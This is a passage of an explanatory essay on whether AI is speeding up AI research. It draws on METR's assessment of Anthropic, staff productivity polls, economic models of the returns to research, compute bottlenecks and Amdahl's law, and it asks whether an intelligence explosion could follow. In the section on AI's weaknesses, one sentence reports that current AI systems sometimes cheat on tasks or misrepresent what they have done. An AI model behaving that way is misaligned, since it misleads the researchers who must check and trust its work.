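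The companies' internal polls are weaker evidence than this survey. Anthropic polled fewer than 20 people for each of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. METR reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and concluded that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

Some signs of higher output don't depend on anyone's opinion. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main channels for getting technical help from other teams, and as far as the company knows, they aren't asking elsewhere. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. The number of experiments per experimenter reached a record in August 2026, though OpenAI's computing power had also grown a lot. It is reasonable to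 conclude that AI saves AI researchers a good deal of time, and that a gain of about 2 to 3 times at the leading companies fits the evidence better than no gain or a tenfold one.

### How much faster AI progresses

Estimates differ greatly on how much faster AI would improve if researchers got 2.5 times as much done. Kwa uses a rule suggested by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the pace of improvement is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, doubling the pace takes 3.5 times the labour. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at about 5 times. Anthropic found a fourfold gain in its poll and estimated that doubling the pace would take a gain roughly ten times as large, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research is very sceptical of that estimate, at least if the gain means people doing the same work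 faster.

The table shows how much three reported gains in output would speed up progress at each exchange rate, assuming that the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of output. The 12-fold gain comes from informal polls of Anthropic's staff in October 2026.

| Gain in researchers' output | If doubling the pace takes 3.5× | If it takes 5× | If it takes 40× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× (Kwa's estimate) | 1.7× | 1.5× | 1.2× |
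| 4× (staff poll, March) | 2.1× | 1.8× | 1.3× |
| 12× (staff polls, October) | 3.9× | 2.9× | 1.6× |

The alternative is to measure the pace directly, as METR did for Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the most important evidence so far. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers had access to data on training and computing, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. They tracked progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number.

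The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In one year, Anthropic made about as much progress as in the previous two. METR, which considers more than the index, judges that capabilities on well-specified tasks are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR allows for anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

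METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from training compute growing faster. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. On those figures, the pace doubled, but it would have risen to only 1.2 times the old rate without the additional help from AI. That additional help therefore made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, on top of whatever help AI already gave before October 2025. This is consistent with Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which described research as significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

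A factor of 1.7 matches Kwa's 2.5-fold gain in output at the 3.5-fold exchange rate. It would also roughly match the 12-fold gain that staff reported if the 40-fold exchange rate were right, so measuring the pace can't settle how much more productive researchers have become. METR has separate reasons to discount the 12-fold figure. Staff answered quickly in informal Slack polls, and one person's improvement is not the same as an improvement across the whole company.

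#### Is the acceleration real, and is it due to AI?

The size of the speedup depends on when the faster trend began. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes a similar, earlier analysis by Anthropic, based on fewer models. In that analysis, the pace had risen by a factor of 1.86 if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.28 if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6. Moving the start by one model more than doubles the estimate, so most of the estimated speedup comes from the single jump to Mythos Preview.

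METR had scores for several later models, including unreleased ones. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* grants that the public models' scores alone could reflect a one-time jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but argues that the unreleased models' scores rule this out. The unreleased models' scores also explain why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 times Anthropic gave when it released the smaller model Haiku 5.5.

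Progress has sped up this much before with hardly any AI help. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. That change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a shift towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. A new training method could have caused some of the latest acceleration too. METR's 80% estimate is meant to separate AI's contribution from such causes, but outsiders are less able to check it than any other part of the assessment.

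METR has listed reasons its figure could be too high. The tasks in the index are easy to verify, and progress on such tasks may be faster than on others. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the present look fast. But the estimate is for October 2026, and the pace could rise further as AI takes over more of the research.

A more basic problem with the evidence is that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the report, removed most of what METR considered the most useful support for its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended this by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carried in full. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions,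 including that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's researchers disagreed about some of the findings, and that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

The result was higher than some well-informed people expected. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Researchers who were doubtful but found a twofold speed-up deserve more trust than a company's poll of its own staff. Still, this is one assessment of one company, and there is no equivalent for OpenAI or Google.

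Whether each improvement arrives sooner than the last depends less on the size of the current speed-up than on how much each further gain in capability adds to it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate this roughly by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's benefit to engineers was still in doubt. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on Epoch's index. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, which they think is very likely too high, each point has added an average of about 9% to productivity, short of the 15% their model requires for self-sustaining acceleration. They believe the gain per point has been rising, but confirming this would require figures that companies don't publish, such as how research spending divides between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

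### What AI still does badly

The people METR interviewed at Anthropic said that AI advances research mainly as an assistant, and that its fully autonomous contributions are still small, though there are signs that they will soon matter more. Similarly, OpenAI's records show that in the six months to July 2026, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

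AI does best when someone else has set the goal and success is easy to measure. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The program left a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs would gain far less. Agents have also done well on a whole research project. Anthropic had them work on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined run time, for about $18,000. But the agents' method didn't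 carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it.

Anthropic tested judgement more directly using real research sessions in which someone had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then chose between that suggestion and what the person did. Across 129 such moments, the judging copy chose Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. On another 127 moments, where the person's next move had been strong, it chose the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

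One would expect those two results from a model with fairly average judgement, because ordinary suggestions will often beat an expert's mistakes and usually lose to an expert's best ideas. The rise from 51% to 64% in about five months is better evidence, because Anthropic tested both models on the same moments.

The evidence on research ideas is mixed. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems predict more accurately than experts which ideas will work. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto in which AI-generated ideas for AI research got high ratings compared with human ones. But an idea can be rated highly and still fail when tried. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper on four attempts at autonomous research, in which Trehan and Chopra found weaknesses in both taste (the sense of what is worth pursuing) and execution.

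AI is also weak at difficult debugging. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the test results that Anthropic and OpenAI publish with their models show that AI generally beats people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but solves few complex debugging problems. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days, and that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. To catch cheating and misrepresentation, researchers must read even correct work closely, which uses up part of the time that AI saved.

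## When faster research makes itself faster

A one-off speed-up, however large, doesn't make progress keep accelerating. Suppose each nine of reliability takes 12 months, and AI then makes research 1.7 times as fast, the speed-up that METR's figures imply for Anthropic. Every nine after that takes about seven months. The time per nine keeps falling only if AI's contribution keeps growing.

### Work per nine and time per nine

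Karpathy claimed that every nine takes the same amount of work. The time a nine takes is that work divided by the size of the workforce, which now includes AI systems. If the workforce doubles with every nine, each nine takes half as long as the one before; if it grows by 11%, each takes 90% as long. So Karpathy could be right about the work whether the time per nine stays constant, falls slowly or falls quickly.

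The table shows how much the rate of shortening matters if the first nine takes 12 months.

| Time for each nine, compared with the last | Time for five nines | Limit for any number of nines |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23 months | 24 months |
| 75% | 37 months | 48 months |
| 90% | 49 months | 120 months |
| 100% | 60 months | none |

If the first nine takes 12 months and each later one takes 90% as long as the one before, five nines take just over four years. To fit five nines into two years, each would have to take no more than about 52% as long as the one before. If the first nine took six months instead, about 89% would be enough.

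If each added nine of reliability took twice as much work as the last, because rarer failures are harder to find, the workforce would have to double with every nine to keep the pace steady. Progress would accelerate only if the workforce grew faster than the work each nine takes.

### A toy model of the race

Research on this question mostly measures progress in doublings of algorithmic efficiency. Each doubling halves the computing needed for the same result. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Davidson and Daniel Eth, uses a toy model in which AI does all the research and the hardware never changes.

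At first the hardware can run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AI researchers. Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. The second doubling takes six papers, which the two researchers finish in three months. The third takes 18 papers, which four researchers finish in four and a half months. Each doubling takes one and a half times as long as the one before, so progress keeps slowing even though the workforce keeps growing.

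If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes a month and a half, the third takes just over a month, and all the doublings together take less than eight months. The tipping point is a factor of exactly two, because each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce.

The number of efficiency doublings needed for each nine is uncertain. If it is several, the time per nine can shrink quickly even when the time per doubling shrinks modestly. For example, if a nine took three doublings, and each doubling took 90% as long as the one before, each nine would take 73% as long as the last.

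### The general condition

The supplement to Chan and colleagues' paper derives the tipping point from a standard equation in the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed if λ is 1, and less than doubles it if λ is below 1, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder it becomes to improve efficiency by a given percentage as A rises.

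Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

growth rate = L^λ × A^(−β)

If β is positive and the number of researchers stays fixed, this rate falls as A rises. Companies have to keep hiring to maintain the same percentage growth.

Full automation changes this because the product of the research can then do research. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. We can then replace L with A, leaving out a constant:

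growth rate ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β, or in other words if

r = λ/β > 1

The returns to research effort, r, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In Forethought's toy model, r is about 0.6 if each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, and about 1.7 if it takes 1.5 times as many. When r is exactly 1, efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate.

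The inference from efficiency to labour is most secure when developers use their gains to run more copies of the same system. If they train smarter systems instead, the equation needs a way to convert greater intelligence into an equivalent number of researchers. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion to A, an assumption they call potentially questionable. It could underestimate the gain, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

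It could also be too high if extra copies soon run out of useful things to do. Cunningham and colleagues cite METR's tests of agents on a public contest to speed up training a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 per 1% speed-up, and returns on that spending diminished much more slowly.

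### Harder ideas can still come faster

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence of diminishing returns. It compared research effort with results across a range of industries, products and firms, and found that effort had risen substantially while research productivity had fallen sharply. In its most famous example, doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

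Chips are evidence that r can be above 1. An 18-fold rise in the number of researchers is a little over four doublings. If chip density doubled every two years, it doubled about 20 times over four decades, or nearly five times for each doubling of researchers. Forethought reports similar values of r from Davidson's earlier work, about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, but warns that both may be too high. Both estimates are also based on all research spending, including equipment, and Chan and colleagues point out that r is lower when only labour grows.

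Despite these high returns, chip progress didn't become a runaway process, because companies still had to hire engineers to design new chips, even though better chips helped those engineers. If AI research were fully automated, Chan and colleagues expect that even today's rate of efficiency gains would expand the AI research workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

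### How researchers estimate r

The same equation gives a way to estimate r before AI does all the research. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, growth in effort must have just offset the growing difficulty, which happens when

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

For instance, Forethought cites a study in which the median family of computer algorithms became 28% more efficient each year on large problems. Programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by roughly 7% a year, so r would be about 4. Forethought puts little trust in this number because nobody knows how many of those programmers and graduates worked on better algorithms.

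It relies more on Epoch AI's estimates for particular fields. The central values are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under constraints), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for learning to act by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant to modern AI. It then raises its estimate to a range of about 1 to 4, because these figures leave out new capabilities and many improvements that developers make after the main training run. Finally, it cuts the range to 0.5 to 2 to allow for fixed hardware. These adjustments are large and rest mostly on judgement, and the final range includes both progress that slows down and progress that keeps speeding up.

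Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, made new estimates for three fields of AI. They used the number of published papers to represent research effort and took the pace of software progress from earlier studies. The central estimates ran from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest was for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 3.2, entirely above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields were 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7.

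Counting papers about language is a crude way to measure effort because it leaves out work in other fields that language models rely on, such as residual connections, which came from image recognition. Ho and Whitfill therefore also looked at inputs at OpenAI since late 2022. They estimated that computing grew at an annual rate of about 1.3 and staff at 0.85, while efficiency grew at 1.1. These rates are continuously compounded, so 1.1 means that efficiency triples in a year. Computing accounts for about two thirds of research spending, and weighting the inputs by their share of spending gives growth in effort of about 1.15 a year. Dividing growth in efficiency by growth in effort gives an r of 1.1/1.15, or 0.96.

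That puts r just below 1, although the paper counts in the same post put it well above 1. The OpenAI figure is biased because it leaves out academic research that the company draws on. Ho and Whitfill expect academic staff and computing to grow more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the growth in effort and raise r. They also had only an average rate of software progress, so they couldn't check year by year whether progress was steady.

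These estimates may all be too high if hardware is fixed. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period they cover, and some gains that researchers credited to better algorithms may have depended on that growth. A simple adjustment for fixed experimental compute lowers Ho and Whitfill's estimates by two thirds, which puts all of them below 1.

### From r to a timetable

Chan and colleagues turn the estimates into a timetable. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central values gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. The difference between the two exponents is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 8.5 doublings, progress is ten times as fast as it was at the start.

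They assume that the first doubling after full automation takes 4.5 months, the recent doubling time for training efficiency from software improvements alone. Nine doublings, each taking 76% as long as the last, would take about 17 months. If nothing else gets in the way, a year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The timetable is sensitive to the λ of 1.40. Taken literally, it means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers helped each other more than they got in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call a value above 1 unrealistic when discussing earlier estimates, and hope that the ratio of λ to β is sound even where the separate numbers aren't. But the ratio only determines whether progress accelerates, and how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. If r stays at 1.4 but λ is 1, progress reaches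 the tenfold pace after 23 months instead of 17.

The table repeats the calculation for other values of r, with λ equal to 1 and a first doubling of 4.5 months.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time until the pace is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 135% | never |
| 1 | 100% | never |
| 1.2 | 89% | 37 months |
| 1.4 | 82% | 23 months |
| 1.9 | 72% | 14 months |
| 3 | 63% | 11 months |

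Ho and Whitfill's central range of 1.2 to 1.9 thus implies times from just over a year to just over three years. All of these times assume that r stays constant, but it must eventually fall below 1 because physics limits what a fixed amount of hardware can do.

#### The jump at the start

A first doubling of 4.5 months could be too slow, since it assumes the newly automated workforce has no advantage over today's researchers. Chan and colleagues also estimate the size of that workforce. OpenAI can generate around 10 trillion tokens a day, and in one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million AI researchers. A tenfold error either way would make it 2 million or 200 million, compared with the thousands of people who do this work at the leading companies now.

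This assumes that an AI as good as an expert takes no more computing power to run than today's systems. Forethought says this could be wrong, because the first AI to match human researchers might have to think for thousands of seconds to produce what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, at least until efficiency improved.

Forethought roughly guesses that the extra labour would cut the doubling time from about six months to a month or two. If the first doubling takes one month, every time in the table's last column falls by more than three quarters. Progress can be fast at first even if it later fizzles. With r at 0.7, the first five doublings would take about 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency would rise about 30-fold in just under a year. Forethought compares that to the recent yearly improvement of the best AI systems from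 software, better chips and bigger budgets combined.

An r below 1 therefore rules out runaway acceleration, but not a year of very fast progress. So over two years, the jump in labour at full automation could matter more than whether r is slightly above or below 1.

#### Acceleration without infinity

Infinitely many doublings in Chan and colleagues' series would take about 19 months in total, at which point the equation gives infinite efficiency. Nobody takes that result literally. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many brilliant researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish.

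Ord argues that the infinity arises because the equation treats improvement as continuous. Real improvements come in cycles, since a company has to build and deploy a better system before that system can help with the next one. Infinitely many cycles can fit into a finite time only if they shrink towards zero length quickly enough. If cycles have a minimum length, progress can't become infinite by any date, however much each cycle achieves.

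Research can accelerate extremely even if its cycles never get shorter. Suppose every cycle takes six months, and successive cycles multiply efficiency by 2, 4, 16 and 256. Efficiency then doubles 15 times in two years, including eight times in the last six months. Ord considers this kind of growth, faster than exponential but never infinite, the default outcome when a feedback loop proceeds in steps and returns are increasing. Someone who argues for a fast takeoff can therefore accept that growth never becomes infinite.

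### Is the loop self-sustaining today?

Cunningham and colleagues test whether AI progress is already self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep speeding up without additional human researchers or computing hardware. AI currently does only part of the research, so progress might not become self-sustaining until research is fully automated.

Their condition multiplies three quantities around the loop:

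return to research × extra research effort per point of capability × points of capability from better algorithms > 1

They measure capability in points on Epoch's capabilities index. For the return to research, they divide the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill do. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have staff and experimental compute, so the return is about 1. For the last quantity, they use the relationship between training compute and index scores, which rise by 6.5 points when compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

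With those two values, the condition holds if each point of capability adds at least 15% to research effort, because 1/6.5 is about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research at least 15% more productive.

With their estimate of about 9% (a fourfold gain in productivity spread over 16 points), the loop comes out at

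1 × 0.09 × 6.5 = 0.59

which is well below 1. To see what that means, follow one doubling of algorithmic efficiency around the loop. It raises capability by about 4.5 points. At 9% a point, research effort rises by a factor of about 1.5. But with a return of 1, effort has to double for the next doubling of efficiency to arrive as quickly as the last. AI supplies only part of the increase, and people and hardware have to supply the rest.

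A loop below 1 still speeds up progress. A 1% gain in efficiency leads to a further 0.59%, that gain leads to another 0.35%, and so on:

1 + 0.59 + 0.35 + 0.21 + … = about 2.4

If companies keep adding staff and computing at a steady rate, feedback from faster research can raise the pace of progress to about 2.4 times what those additions would produce alone, and the pace then stays there. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace doubled is therefore compatible with a feedback loop that can't keep speeding itself up.

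Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same conclusion with a different model, built around a number like the reproduction number of an epidemic, with the threshold at 1. More money or more researchers can make progress fast without pushing the number above 1. The number can also pass 1 unnoticed, because growth just above the threshold looks like ordinary acceleration at first. According to Burtsev, a steep line on a benchmark chart is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that AI has passed the threshold. We would have to measure how much each generation of AI improves the research behind the next, and compare that with how much harder the research has become.

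#### The weakest numbers

Cunningham and colleagues call the calibration very rough. The table shows what happens to the result if we change one input at a time.

| Input changed | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| None | 0.59 |
| AI makes researchers 2.5 times as productive, as Kwa estimates, instead of four times | 0.37 |
| Algorithmic efficiency rises 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold | 0.49 |
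| Algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year | 1.2 |

The last row is enough to reverse the conclusion, and there is some evidence for it. Cunningham and colleagues took their threefold rate from a 2024 study of pretraining. They also list two estimates for the whole process of building a model, 3.5-fold a year and a newer one of tenfold. If the tenfold figure is right and effort only tripled, the return to research is about 2. But given how quickly OpenAI has increased its spending on AI coding, effort has probably more than tripled, which would lower the return.

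The gain in research effort per point is the least supported of these numbers, and Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for it. As an average, 9% is probably too high, because it treats a self-reported gain in staff output as a gain in total research effort, which also includes experimental compute.

They also estimate this number in a second way and get a much lower figure. Data from 2023 imply that a one-point gain in capability is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the AI. If running AI workers accounts for a tenth of research spending, one more point adds only 1.5% to 3% to research effort, which gives an estimate of 0.1 to 0.2. By this method, the loop would reach the threshold only if companies spent at least half their research budgets on AI workers. The method assumes that companies have already found the most productive way to split their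 budgets, which is hard to believe while OpenAI is shifting computing to AI coding so quickly. The estimate may be low only because budgets haven't caught up with what AI can do.

On the other hand, an average over 16 points hides any recent improvement. A fourfold gain over 16 points means that research effort doubles every eight points, while the threshold requires it to double about every four and a half. The early models in that range hardly helped, so the latest points have probably each added more than the average of 9%. Anthropic's staff reported a gain that tripled between March and October 2026. Taken at face value, that would put the loop above 1 if the models had gained fewer than about seven points in those months. METR had good reasons to discount the October polls, but a careful version of the same comparison would be one of the best tests. The same people would need to answer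 the same questions for successive models, with some check on their answers.

### Between today and full automation

The estimates of r and the figure of 0.59 describe different stages of automation, so they don't conflict. On Cunningham and colleagues' numbers, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency now adds 0.59% to research effort. In the equation that Chan and colleagues use, the same gain adds 1% after full automation, because all the researchers are then AI systems and the gain applies to all of them.

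At either stage, we can multiply that percentage by r and check whether the result is above 1. Today r would have to be above 1/0.59, or about 1.7. After full automation, it would only have to be above 1.

| Estimate of r | Strength of the loop today | Strength after full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 (OpenAI's inputs) | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| 1.2 (lowest from paper counts) | 0.71 | 1.2 |
| 1.9 (highest from paper counts) | 1.1 | 1.9 |

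The middle row fits Chan and colleagues' claim that current gains fall short of the threshold but newer systems are probably approaching it. In that row, progress isn't self-sustaining with today's partial automation but becomes so later, with no change in r. In the bottom row, the loop is already self-sustaining, but only if the generous 9% figure is right. In the top row, even full automation isn't quite enough to make progress self-sustaining.

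With r at 1.4, the loop would therefore pass 1 once a 1% gain in efficiency added about 0.7% to research effort, which could happen before research was fully automated. With r below 1, the loop would never pass 1 on fixed hardware, even with full automation, however capable the AI researchers were. On this model, machines that can design better machines lead to an intelligence explosion only if the returns to research are high enough, whereas Good wrote that one would "unquestionably" follow.

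Whether the loop passes the threshold also depends on which laboratories we count as part of it. Burtsev considers several laboratories that learn from each other through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Suppose each improvement at one of two similar companies leads to 0.7 of a further improvement there and 0.4 at the other. Each company's gains would die away if it worked alone, but together the companies have a loop of 1.1, so their gains grow. Measurements inside a single company could miss this. Anthropic takes the effect seriously, since it kept details out of METR's report partly to avoid helping other companies go faster.

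## What can slow the loop

An r above 1 speeds up research only if a growing AI workforce can put its effort to use. Research also takes computing power, data and time, and if any of these runs short, more AI researchers could add very little. Some of the work may also be beyond AI.

### Compute for experiments

Suppose a company has ten researchers and enough computing power for ten experiments a week. AI gives it the equivalent of 1,000 researchers, but its computing power stays the same. If every idea needs a full experiment, the company can still test only ten ideas a week. In that case, labour and compute are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other. They are substitutes if the extra researchers can make up for the lack of compute, for instance by rejecting bad ideas before testing them or by designing smaller experiments that give the same answer.

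Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When salaries rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs uses σ% more compute per researcher. The inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. The table shows how much a hundredfold increase in labour raises total research effort if compute stays fixed and the two inputs start out equally important.

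| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 2× |
| 1 | 10× |
| 2.58 | 35× |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent between 2014 and 2024. Compute got much cheaper relative to salaries, but the companies bought so much more of it that its share of spending grew, which gives a σ of 2.58. If this is right, fixed compute doesn't prevent an intelligence explosion, and the outcome depends on r.

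But the largest models were growing too, and an experiment on a small model may reveal little about what works in a large one. So Whitfill and Wu also measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it allowed, meaning training runs about as big as those for the company's largest models. The price of these experiments rose faster than salaries, yet their share of spending still grew. On this measure, the estimate of σ is −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

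More efficient algorithms wouldn't solve this problem, because they reduce the compute needed for an experiment and for the largest training runs by the same factor. If σ is near zero and hardware is fixed, progress could keep accelerating only if it would also do so with a constant number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

The data are too limited to show which estimate is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, which implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. They warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used nine times as much compute on experiments as on final training runs. Using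 the wrong ratio does no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but with estimates of the ratio this far apart, a change would be hard to notice.

The usual reply is that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already do this from very small scales, and that more research could improve the methods. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. However, Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments as the workforce grew.

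Some algorithms also help only in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If hardware stopped growing, some of that progress would stop too. But researchers may have found ideas that suit large runs because companies kept building bigger models. If hardware were fixed, they would have good reason to look for other ideas, and some evidence suggests they would find them. Better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, at a scale that is now tiny.

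The world's AI computing capacity is still growing, by about 3.3-fold a year according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. But training compute for leading models has grown faster, at four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If both trends continued and research kept the same share of the chips, the number of near-frontier experiments would fall by roughly a sixth to a third each year.

Because hardware was also growing, the recent doubling of Anthropic's pace is weak evidence about what would happen on fixed hardware. *Iron Makes Iron*, a 2026 blog post by an OpenAI employee, reports an objection that Anthropic's progress seems to come from spending on compute, which has grown even faster. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but extra compute for experiments could still have helped.

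### Work that AI can't do

The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up part of a job has a limited effect on the whole. If a share h of the work stays at human speed and the rest becomes s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose 10% of AI research stays at human speed. If AI does the rest ten times as fast, research as a whole goes 5.3 times as fast. If AI does it 100 times as fast, the overall speedup is 9.2 times, and it can't exceed ten times however fast AI works.

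In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), Steve Newman used this law to criticize *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. The forecast behind the scenario estimates how long humans alone would take to get from each milestone to the next without more compute, then divides that time by the speed-up from AI. The table uses the median estimates as Newman reports them and holds each speed-up constant until the next milestone. The last two columns cap the speed-up at 100-fold and tenfold, the limits Amdahl's law sets if 1% or 10% of the work stays at human speed.

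| Step | Humans alone | Speed-up | Time with AI | Capped at 100× | Capped at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 years | 5× | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25× | 9 months | 9 months | 23 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence in every field | 95 years | 250× | 5 months | 11 months | 9.5 years |
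| Total | 117 years | | 22 months | 29 months | 12 years |

Work that AI can't help with adds only seven months if it makes up 1% of AI research, but a decade if it makes up 10%. Newman argued that some such work is likely to remain because AI research involves many activities, including cleaning data, designing tests and managing training runs. If there are 200 such activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and AI can't help with ten of them, research can't go more than 100 times as fast.

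The *AI 2027* forecast had anticipated the objection. If half of researchers' time goes on running experiments, and AI doesn't speed those up, Amdahl's law seems to limit the gain to a factor of two. According to the forecast, AI could exceed that limit by choosing much better experiments, so that each one achieves more. Newman answered that better choices can't make up for every bottleneck, and that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill that AI will probably acquire late.

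In the comments, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave a more basic reply, which one of the forecast's authors endorsed. The forecast defines a superhuman AI researcher as one that can do the whole job of the best human researcher, only faster and in many copies, so AI at that milestone leaves no task to humans. If it works 30 times as fast as people, it also does the ten awkward activities 30 times as fast, even if it is no better at them than a person. The limit in Newman's example then rises from 100 to 3,000.

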